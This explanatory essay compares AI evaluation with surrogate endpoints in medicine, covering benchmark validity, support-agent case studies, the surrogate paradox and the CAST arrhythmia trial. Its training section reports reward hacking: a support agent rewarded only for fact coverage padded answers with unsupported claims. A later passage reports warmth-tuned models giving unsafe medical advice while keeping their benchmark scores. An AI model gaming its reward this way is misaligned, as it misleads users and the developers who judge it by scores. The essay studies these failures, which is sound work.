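# Why AI systems can pass every test and still fail to deliver the intended benefit

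## What does it mean to pass every test and still fail?

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems judge them mostly by tests. A test checks whether a system's output meets a requirement that someone wrote beforehand. A system can pass without making anyone better off, even when nobody cheated and nothing malfunctioned.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses customer support as a running example. A company has an AI agent that answers customers' messages. Before releasing a new version, the company has it answer a set of sample tickets, and a grader (often another language model) checks whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The company also wants the customer's problem solved without a hand-off to a human or a second contact within seven days. Suppose nearly every reply is graded "correct", but many customers write again within the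 week. One of them had asked about a missing refund. The reply stated the refund rules accurately, but the money had gone to a closed bank account, so she wrote again on day five.

The agent's *specification* is the set of requirements the company built it to meet. The grade is a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the thing they want. The *terminal outcome* is the result they want for its own sake, which here is a solved problem. The *intended benefit* is the improvement in that outcome compared with what would have happened without the agent.

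Judging an agent without comparing it to what it replaced can make it look better or worse than it is. An agent that solves 80 percent of problems is no improvement if the old help page also solved 80 percent, and one that solves 40 percent may be a great success if the page solved far fewer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a deployed support agent at T-Tech that answers questions about a customer referral program. Its rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9 percent, which looks poor on its own but is lower than the older scripted bot's 34.1 percent.

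T-Tech could make that comparison because it ran a randomised trial, which software companies call an A/B test. Such a trial assigns people or groups by chance to an intervention or a control, so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the intervention. T-Tech sent about 17,500 conversations to each system over eight days. Because it assigned customers by chance, the two groups should have been similarly patient and had similarly hard questions. But the trial compared whole systems, including a rewritten knowledge base, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trained model.

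Without a control group the comparison gets slippery. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the utility of an AI system as the counterfactual change in what a person is able to do, and write it as a subtraction:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C is a list of measured abilities, such as decision quality or retention of a skill. C_before is either the person's ability before ever using the system or their unassisted ability at the time of the assisted measurement. Subtracting earlier ability attributes to the AI everything else that changed in the meantime. Subtracting present unassisted ability makes the system look better if reliance on it has eroded the skill, because the baseline drops. Comparing against a control group that never used the system avoids both problems.

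### From output to outcome

A person usually comes between a model's output and the final outcome. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) illustrates the difference between output and outcome with a prescription. An AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor reads this and prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome). The full chain has five stages: the model produces an output, a person reads it, that person makes a decision, somebody acts on the decision, and an outcome follows.

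An example with invented numbers shows why the stages after a correct reply matter. Suppose 95 percent of a support agent's replies are correct, 90 percent of the customers who get a correct reply read it properly, 80 percent of those decide to follow it, and 80 percent of those manage to carry it out. If solving a problem requires all four steps, the agent solves 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 55 percent, of problems. Making every reply correct would raise that to 58 percent. Making the instructions clearer instead, so that 90 percent of the customers who decide to follow them succeed, would raise it to 62 percent, but the replies' grades might not change.

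Radiologists have worked with a chain like this since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels at which a scan can be worth something. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) explains them as follows: the machine must produce a reliable image, the image must permit an accurate diagnosis, the diagnosis must change what the doctor thinks, the doctor must change the treatment, the patient must do better, and society must gain. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses this scheme, among other frameworks, when deciding which diagnostic tests to pay for.

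Most of the testing happens near the bottom of that ladder. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) looked for published evidence on 173 AI products that companies may sell in Europe for analysing medical images. Of the 421 papers it added to an earlier review, 57 percent measured the software's accuracy on its own. About 24 percent reached the level of the doctor's thinking or higher. A paper could count towards that 24 percent by showing only that radiologists diagnose better with the software than without it, so the share that followed patients to an outcome must be smaller. The review found no peer-reviewed papers for about a third of the products.

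The usual test for a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. We observe a high score on the word problems and infer from it that the model can reason mathematically. How far that inference holds is a matter of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure traits such as personality directly; *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl.

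Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 such benchmarks. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Even a benchmark with excellent construct validity may measure only the model's output. A perfect measure of whether replies are correct would still not capture the closed bank account. *CIRCLE* (2026) distinguishes primary effects, which are a model's immediate outputs in an isolated setting, from the secondary effects those outputs have in everyday life, and describes current AI evaluation as mostly concerned with the primary ones.

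### Four ways the chain fails

An AI system can pass every test and still fail to deliver the intended benefit because the test measures the wrong thing, because nobody acts on a good output, because a harm or bottleneck elsewhere cancels the gain, or because optimisation raises the test score without improving what the test is meant to measure. It helps to distinguish these causes because they need different remedies.

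Measuring the wrong thing is easiest to see in support software. *Autonomous Resolution*, a definition page from the vendor Intercom, distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which usually require the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, from "soft" ones, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Soft resolutions can therefore include customers who gave up as well as those who were satisfied. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this kind of substitution proxy displacement, and one of their cases is a health-care algorithm that optimised for insurers' costs instead of patients' need for care. A test can also miss important failures because of what it omits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more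 likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

A good output also achieves nothing if nobody acts differently because of it. Waite and colleagues cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38 percent of CT scans to protect themselves against lawsuits. Doctors changed the care of 2.2 percent of the patients scanned for that reason. A scan that finds no injury can rightly leave a treatment plan unchanged, so the scans of the other 97.8 percent were not all wasted. But grading the images for sharpness or accuracy would not have shown which scans mattered. In customer support, a correct set of instructions similarly fails to help if the customer abandons it at step four of eleven.

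Sometimes people do act and the action helps, but the gain is lost elsewhere. Between 15 and 30 percent of imaging tests turn up abnormalities unrelated to the patient's complaint, and these lead to more tests and treatments that may do no good. Waite and colleagues report a survey in which 86.7 percent of 376 American internists said such findings had harmed patients of theirs. Radiologists also already work at or near capacity, so each scan of little value takes time from someone else's. A support agent that clears the easy tickets could similarly burden the human staff who take over its half-finished ones. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) says that organisations in general have little means of seeing whether AI creates value or will "merely shift burdens to new parts of the workflow".

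The remaining failure, in which optimisation exploits the test, needs a word on training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. T-Tech trained its support agent this way. Leaving aside a bonus for searching the knowledge base and some penalties, the reward was

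p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the answer's factual claims that the agent's retrieved evidence supports, and c is, roughly, the share of the verified facts in a human operator's reply that the answer also contains. An answer with nothing false in it and none of the operator's facts earns 0.3. With all of those facts it earns 1. If it contains all of them but half its claims lack support, it earns 0.5.

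The company arrived at this formula after simpler ones went wrong. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only c, a separate grader flagged 76.7 percent of the agent's text answers for hallucination, meaning mostly unsupported or distorted claims. Extra claims cost nothing under that reward, and some of them might hit. When they rewarded only p, the rate fell to 24.8 percent, but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need was 61.8 percent, against 86.8 percent with c alone. Covering the right facts is a perfectly sensible sign of a good reply when a human operator writes it. It became a bad sign once training pushed on it and on nothing else. (Gaining reward in ways that do not serve the designer's goal goes by the name of *reward hacking*.)

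Some real cases are hard to classify. T-Tech also trained a version with an added reward for matching templates of how operators answer. The template-matching grader rated its replies above the final version's in 74.2 percent of non-tied comparisons. With live customers, it closed 78.6 percent of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4 percent for the final version. Perhaps template-matching was a useful measure until the model was trained on it, or perhaps sounding like an operator never had much to do with settling a customer's question. The template version also hallucinated more in offline tests, which could by itself explain some of the difference.

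### Ordinary bugs

A fair way to distinguish this kind of failure from a bug is to ask whether a better test of the same kind would expose it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its support agents, and gives the example of an agent that skips verifying a customer's address. The automated grader flags the omission, and the team finds the part of the instructions responsible, fixes it and runs the test again. Had the grader missed the omission, more sample conversations or a sharper grading rule would have exposed it. Neither would help the customer with the closed bank account, because the replies in that case are correct.

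### Three names for the gap, and how common it is

Medicine, measurement theory and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) describe this problem in different terms. Medical researchers speak of a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Measurement theorists say that a test lacks construct validity. Alignment researchers speak of reward misspecification, in which a training signal ranks some behaviours differently from the way the designer would. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues uses "goal misspecification" for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended, such as when a company wants a helpful and accurate product but trains the model to predict the next word. Medical researchers ask whether the measure moves with the patient's health, measurement theorists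 ask what the test measures, and alignment researchers ask what a system will learn to do if it is trained on that measure alone.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, health care, software engineering and law in which systems with good test results proved less useful in practice. The cases show that the problem occurs in many fields, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj specifically looked for such cases.

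At Nubank, by contrast, better offline results went with happier customers. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of an agent that deals with undelivered bank cards, and the versions that failed fewer offline tests also had higher customer satisfaction. The two with the largest offline improvements, which cut failures by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. A version that barely improved offline gained almost nothing. The share of customers served without a human also rose, by 29 points, so the team did not raise satisfaction by passing more of the difficult customers to humans. This is good evidence that offline tests can track something customers care about. However, it comes from about ten versions of one agent, and the team used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before customers used them, so the comparison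 is missing any version that tested badly but would have served people well. Customers also rated their satisfaction straight after the conversation, before their card had arrived.

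## When does improving a proxy improve the goal?

At Nubank, better test results went with happier customers. If a company could count on that, it could judge a new version of its support agent without trying it on customers. Drug developers want the same shortcut, because a trial that follows patients until they die can take many years, while one that measures tumours or blood pressure can finish much sooner. Such a measure is called a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17 and 78 percent of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and on what counts as a surrogate. Statisticians have worked since the 1980s on when to believe such trials.

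### The treatment has to work through the surrogate

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. To turn this into something researchers can check, Prentice required the surrogate to capture the whole connection between treatment and outcome. With Z for the treatment a patient gets, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, the requirement is

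P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient got should not change our estimate of the patient's chances. If the surrogate is whether a heart arrhythmia stops, patients whose arrhythmia stops must die at the same rate with or without the drug, and the same must be true among patients whose arrhythmia continues.

Statisticians usually add three conditions to this one. The treatment must change both the surrogate, P(S | Z) ≠ P(S), and the outcome, P(T | Z) ≠ P(T). The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, P(T | S) ≠ P(T), as any sensible candidate does.

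Prentice applied the main requirement to breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. Screening must make no difference to the breast cancer death rate among women with no advanced diagnosis, so "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are hardly ever fatal. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women who do have an advanced diagnosis, so "advanced" has to be narrow enough that the cancers it includes are equally deadly whether or not the woman went to screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet, and there may be no definition that meets both.

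A measure can also meet the requirement for one treatment but not for another. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably would not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using such substitutes, and pointed to a large American prevention trial in which the treated men improved their blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol compared with the controls, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

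### What one trial can show

The criteria are awkward to check in a single trial because one of them requires a demonstrated effect on the outcome, and a trial large enough to demonstrate that effect can assess the treatment without a surrogate. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) applied the criteria to two large trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with time until the disease progressed as the surrogate and survival as the outcome. The effect on survival had a P value of 0.079, which means that equally good treatments would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The usual cut-off is 5 percent, so strictly speaking the surrogate failed the criteria.

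Prentice's main requirement has a different weakness. It is met only if the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate, but a small trial will often miss an effect that exists. A surrogate therefore passes more easily when researchers collect less data.

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect left after adjusting for the surrogate) / (total effect)

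A perfect surrogate accounts for the whole treatment effect, so the proportion it explains is 1. In the ovarian trials the proportion was 1.34, because the effect that remained after accounting for the surrogate was in the opposite direction from the total effect. In a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight, it was 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.19 to 1.41, which rules out almost nothing. A proportion that can be negative or greater than 1 is hard to use.

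### How a treatment can improve the surrogate and kill more patients

Even if patients with a better surrogate do better, a treatment that improves the surrogate may not help them. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why.

Some patients have an arrhythmia that raises their risk of dying. Without a drug, the arrhythmia stops by itself in 20 percent of them. Patients whose arrhythmia stops die at a rate of 2 percent and the others at 6 percent, so 5.2 percent die overall. A new drug stops the arrhythmia in 80 percent of patients. If arrhythmia were the whole story, deaths would fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 percent. But the drug is also toxic and adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of dying, so 6.8 percent die. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the results would look like this:

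| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia stops | 200 patients, 4 deaths (2%) | 800 patients, 48 deaths (6%) |
| Arrhythmia continues | 800 patients, 48 deaths (6%) | 200 patients, 20 deaths (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 patients, 52 deaths (5.2%) | 1,000 patients, 68 deaths (6.8%) |

In both groups, patients whose arrhythmia stops die less often than the rest. Pooling the two groups doesn't expose the problem either: 52 of the 1,000 patients whose arrhythmia stopped died, against 68 of the 1,000 whose arrhythmia continued. The drug stops arrhythmias, stopped arrhythmias go with survival, and the drug kills 16 more patients per thousand. This is the *surrogate paradox*, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named and defined. (It is not only a thought experiment, as the CAST trial of real arrhythmia drugs showed.)

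The drug fails Prentice's requirement, which implies that patients whose arrhythmia stopped should die at the same rate with or without the drug. Among those patients, 2 percent died without it and 6 percent died with it. But in a trial with only 100 patients in each group, researchers would expect fewer than one death among the 20 untreated patients whose arrhythmia stopped, and about five among the 80 treated ones. They could not tell from so few deaths that the rates differ.

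Even a perfect correlation between a surrogate and an outcome does not guarantee that improving one improves the other. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) considers a surrogate that predicts the outcome perfectly within each group, so that all the patients in a group lie on one straight line. If the treated and untreated groups have different lines, a treatment can improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an untreated person's risk of bowel cancer in percent equals the number of polyps in the bowel, and a treated person's risk equals twice that number. If untreated people average five polyps and treated people three, the treatment has cut polyps by 40 percent but raised the cancer risk from 5 percent to 6. Prentice's requirement is, in effect, that the two lines coincide.

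Lines can differ in this way because surrogates often combine cases that carry different risks. Some polyps can turn into cancer and others never will, so a drug that clears away mostly harmless ones leaves a higher share of dangerous ones. The paper's real example is a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer. Fewer men on finasteride than on placebo developed prostate cancer, but more had the high-grade kind, which is more often fatal. The result shows that "any prostate cancer" was a poor measure of what the men were worried about, but it doesn't show that finasteride caused more deaths, because the trial counted only cancers.

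### Other routes to the paradox

The hypothetical arrhythmia drug causes harm through toxicity, which affects the outcome without acting through the surrogate. Other effects can bypass the surrogate too. If such an effect is helpful, the drug does more good than predicted from the surrogate, and if it is harmful, its size determines whether the drug still does any good overall. With 1 point of toxicity instead of 4, the drug would still have saved lives, though fewer than predicted. At 2.4 points, the harm would have exactly cancelled the benefit.

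VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox can arise in other ways. The surrogate and the outcome may simply share a cause, as Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023). Suppose half the patients have mild heart damage and die at a rate of 2 percent, and half have severe damage and die at a rate of 8 percent. The arrhythmia is a harmless by-product of the damage and stops by itself in 30 percent of the mild cases and 10 percent of the severe ones. Patients whose arrhythmia stops will then die at a rate of 3.5 percent and the others at 5.4 percent, only because the first group has a larger share of mild cases. A drug that stopped every arrhythmia would save nobody, and any toxicity would make it harmful. The same can happen in customer support, where easy questions tend to get correct replies and also to stay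 solved, whoever answers them.

Randomisation doesn't remove this problem. It makes the two groups alike at the start, but whether a patient's arrhythmia stops after treatment begins still depends on that patient's characteristics.

The paradox can arise even if the drug has no toxicity and the arrhythmia does cause deaths, because the drug may improve the surrogate in people for whom it doesn't matter. Take another invented example with 1,000 patients. In 900 of them the arrhythmia is harmless, and 2 percent die whether or not it stops. It is dangerous in the other 100, of whom 10 percent die if it stops and 40 percent if it continues. Without the drug, the arrhythmia stops in a fifth of each group, and 18 + 34 = 52 patients die. With the drug, it stops in 800 of the 900 patients in whom it is harmless but in none of the other 100, including the 20 in whom it would have stopped without the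 drug. Now 18 + 40 = 58 patients die. Deaths rise even though the share of patients whose arrhythmia stops goes from 20 to 80 percent and stopping it harms no one.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports VanderWeele's proposal to ask, for any new surrogate, whether each of these routes is likely. If the answer is "probably not" for every route, we can trust the surrogate more. These answers are judgements based on what is known about the disease and the treatment, and least is known when the treatment is new.

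Formal conditions that exclude the paradox do exist. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set taken from work by Parast and colleagues:

- In each group, people with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
- Whatever threshold one picks for the surrogate, at least as large a share of treated people as of untreated people exceed it.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

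The last condition is a relaxed version of Prentice's requirement. It allows the treatment to help patients in ways that bypass the surrogate, but not to harm them in such ways. The toxic drug fails this condition because, among patients whose arrhythmia stopped, 6 percent of those on the drug died, compared with 2 percent of those without it. The other drug fails it among patients whose arrhythmia continued, since 21 percent of those on the drug died, compared with 5.8 percent of those without it. Verifying the condition requires data on the outcome, which trials use a surrogate to avoid collecting. In a new trial that measures only the surrogate, researchers have to assume the condition holds.

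### Comparing patients with themselves

Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate can also mislead. In the first example, the arrhythmia stopped without treatment in 200 patients, but the 800 treated patients whose arrhythmia stopped include many in whom it would otherwise have continued. The treated group may therefore be sicker, in which case a difference in death rates is weak evidence about the drug.

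Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way round this in 2002, called *principal stratification*, which Weir and Taylor describe in *Informed decision-making* (2022). Each patient has two potential results on the surrogate, one with the treatment and one without, and researchers group patients by the pair. In the arrhythmia example, a patient's arrhythmia would stop either way, continue either way, stop only with the drug, or stop only without it. Since the drug doesn't change which group a patient belongs to, comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair. If the surrogate is good, the treatment should not affect the outcome in the two groups where it doesn't affect the surrogate. Arrhythmia fails this test for the toxic drug, because the drug adds 4 points to the death rate of patients whose arrhythmia would have stopped anyway.

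Nobody can observe both results for the same patient, so researchers need extra assumptions to estimate which group each patient belongs to. The paradox can also still occur when a surrogate passes this test. The drug that treats the wrong patients passes because it affects survival only by changing the arrhythmia, so it has no effect on survival in patients whose arrhythmia doesn't change. Chen and colleagues showed more generally that a surrogate can satisfy several published definitions, including this one, and still mislead about the direction of the effect. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens therefore also consider groups in which the surrogate does change, and estimate how well the size of the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome.

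### Plotting many trials

Buyse and colleagues looked at past trials that had measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and checked whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate had also had larger effects on the outcome. They didn't try to prove that the treatment works through the surrogate.

The method can be drawn as a graph with one dot for each trial. A dot's horizontal position is the treated group's average surrogate minus the control group's, and its vertical position is the same difference for the outcome. Researchers then fit a line through the dots and calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. R² ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate predicts nothing about the effect on the outcome, to 1, where every dot lies on the line and the prediction is exact. Nubank's comparison of its agent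 versions is similar, with a dot for each version, and Schultzberg uses this theory for AI evaluations.

The arrhythmia example shows what the graph adds. Imagine a whole class of such drugs, all adding 4 points of toxicity but stopping arrhythmias in different shares of patients. If a drug stops the arrhythmia in x percentage points more patients than recover without it, the change in the death rate, in percentage points, is

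4 − 0.04x

The drug in the table has x = 60, which gives 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 more deaths per hundred patients. Every drug in the class lies exactly on this line, so R² is 1, even though Prentice's requirement fails for all of them. The largest possible x is 80, because 20 percent of patients recover without help, and even there the formula gives 0.8 more deaths per hundred. The line therefore correctly shows that no drug in the class is worth taking. If the toxicity were 2 points, the line would cross zero at x = 50, and only drugs with a larger x would save lives. A surrogate that misses part of the effect can still be useful if that part is predictable.

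This is *trial-level* surrogacy. The more familiar correlation, between a patient's surrogate measure and the same patient's outcome, is *individual-level* surrogacy, and a measure can have either without the other. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) mentions trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, yet the treatments' effects on tumour shrinkage were very poorly correlated with their effects on survival. Perhaps shrinkage was partly a sign that a patient would have lived longer anyway. A doctor can reasonably use shrinkage to judge how a patient is doing, but a regulator who chose the drug that shrank the most tumours could easily choose the wrong one. Weir and Taylor note that guidance for NICE, which advises Britain's health service on what to pay for, warns that individual-level association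 alone is not sufficient.

Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 points for the graph. The results were encouraging, with a trial-level R² of about 0.94 and an individual-level R² of about 0.89. They accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival, although it had failed strict significance tests. They also acknowledged that using it would save little time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

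The macular degeneration trial gave 36 data points, one for each centre. The surrogate was the change in a patient's eyesight after six months, and the outcome was the change in the same patient's eyesight after twelve. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, too low for a reliable surrogate. Even an early measurement of the right quantity can be an unreliable proxy for its later value.

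Both figures deserve some caution because a few of the centres had only two patients. In centres that small, chance differences in who joined the treated group push the surrogate and the outcome in the same direction, so some of the agreement between centres may only reflect the correlation between individual patients.

### How large an improvement is enough?

R² measures how closely the dots follow the line, but a drug company also needs to know how much its drug has to improve the surrogate before anyone should expect patients to live longer. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure of the same name, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, researchers draw a band around the line, wide enough that a new trial should land inside it 95 percent of the time. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate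 at which the band's less favourable edge crosses "no effect on the outcome".

In 2008, Buyse and colleagues calculated how much a colorectal cancer drug must improve a surrogate measure before it can be expected to lengthen survival. They measured effects as hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event in the treated group by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.86 means the rate is 14 percent lower. For early disease, they used ten trials with 10,255 patients, and the surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. The threshold was 0.93, so a drug that cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7 percent could be expected to lengthen survival. For advanced disease, they used ten trials with 3,089 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the threshold was 0.86. These thresholds apply when the effect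 on the surrogate is known exactly. In practice the effect is estimated, so the whole confidence interval for the new drug's hazard ratio on the surrogate should lie below the threshold.

The result for advanced disease depended heavily on a single 150-patient trial that showed extreme benefits. With that trial included, the correlation between the two effects was 0.99, an R² of about 0.98. Without it, the correlation was 0.74, an R² of about 0.55, and the threshold moved to 0.77. The researchers found no fault in the trial that would justify dropping it. When they fitted the line with a method that gives less weight to outliers, the slope fell from 0.81 to 0.45. For a drug that cuts the rate of progression or death by 20 percent, the original line predicts a 14 percent cut in the death rate, and the flatter line predicts about 6 percent. With only ten data points, a correlation of 0.99 is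 weaker evidence than it looks. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because a patient who dies before the cancer progresses counts as an event in both the surrogate and the outcome.

A high R² doesn't rule out the paradox either. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on a method by Elliott and colleagues that uses the same cloud of dots to estimate the probability that the next trial will show a benefit on the surrogate but harm on the outcome. That probability depends on where the cloud lies as well as how narrow it is. If a class of treatments has small effects on the outcome, some dots will fall on the harmful side of zero even when the correlation is very strong, whereas a loose correlation may be safe if the effects are large. Weir and Taylor report that a German agency, IQWiG, has fixed cut-offs for accepting a surrogate, but Weir and Taylor expect the right level to depend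 on the context.

### When the treatment is of a new kind

This assumes that the next treatment will resemble the ones on the graph. Cholesterol is the standard counterexample. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths, so a graph of statin trials would make cholesterol look like a good surrogate. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased heart disease. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* suggests that the therapy may do this by making blood clot more readily in the arteries of the heart, an effect that statin trials could not have revealed.

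The 4 points of toxicity in the arrhythmia formula apply to one class of drugs. A drug that stops arrhythmias by another mechanism might add 1 point or 10, and its dot would fall on a different line. Buyse and colleagues expressed the same reservation about their thresholds. Their trials had tested conventional chemotherapy. Antibody drugs, which act on tumours quite differently, were already reaching patients, so they suggested checking the relationship again with trials of the new drugs.

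Researchers can test a graph's predictions on the trials they already have. In *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) hide the outcome of one trial, predict it from that trial's surrogate and all the other trials, and check whether the real result falls within the predicted range. They repeat this for each trial. If the hidden trial tested a drug with the same mechanism as the others, a successful prediction is only weak evidence about drugs with a different mechanism. A harder test would be to hide all the trials of one mechanism at once and predict their outcomes from the rest.

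Testing whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the real outcome takes a varied collection of trials, including treatments that worked well and ones that didn't. In two earlier colorectal cancer trials, interferon had no overall effect on progression or survival, and its effects on the two were hardly correlated, possibly because there was so little real effect to correlate. Trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome are also scarce, since the appeal of a surrogate is that it lets researchers stop early. Manyara and colleagues urge researchers who use a surrogate to record the real outcome as well, even in trials too small to draw conclusions from it, because those results can help validate the surrogate later and may reveal harms it misses.

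## What happened when drugs were approved on surrogate endpoints?

Regulators have approved drugs based on surrogate endpoints for decades, and researchers can now check many of those decisions against what later happened to patients. The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and its electrical system. As a result, the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, commonly contracts before it has filled, which doctors call a ventricular extra beat. Cardiologists wanted to stop these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart, and large studies had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias (Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of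 Sponsorship Bias?*). Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats were also more likely to die, however well their hearts pumped (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

Leefmann, relying on Bennett Holman's account, describes a conference that drug companies organised with the FDA, the agency that licenses drugs in the United States. The question was whether a company must show that its drug prevents deaths or only that it suppresses extra beats. The experts disagreed, and several FDA members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit, but the agency accepted the surrogate. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers' estimates.

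The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first gave each patient a drug and used a portable monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), it did so in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989. The main trial included only those patients, and randomly assigned them to either the drug that had already worked for them or a placebo.

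In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to Journal Watch. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but researchers soon found similar results for it.

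CAST was an example of the surrogate paradox in real patients. Doctors had missed the danger partly because they had no control group. Some people with damaged hearts die of arrhythmias even without the drugs, so a doctor who sees such a death has little reason to suspect the drug. Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that earlier data on more than 3,000 patients taking the two drugs had shown no sign of the danger.

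There was also less to gain than doctors had thought. In the placebo group, only nine of 725 patients died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest. That was about as low as the rate of arrhythmic death in earlier trials among heart attack survivors with no arrhythmia. A perfect drug would have spared about one patient in 80 over those ten months, so even a small added risk could outweigh the benefit. Among patients taking encainide or flecainide, 33 died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest.

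The surrogate could also have led doctors to overlook a good drug. Maloney pointed out that beta blockers had improved survival in patients with ventricular arrhythmias after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how many extra beats they suppressed might have preferred encainide to a beta blocker.

### How far does the result apply?

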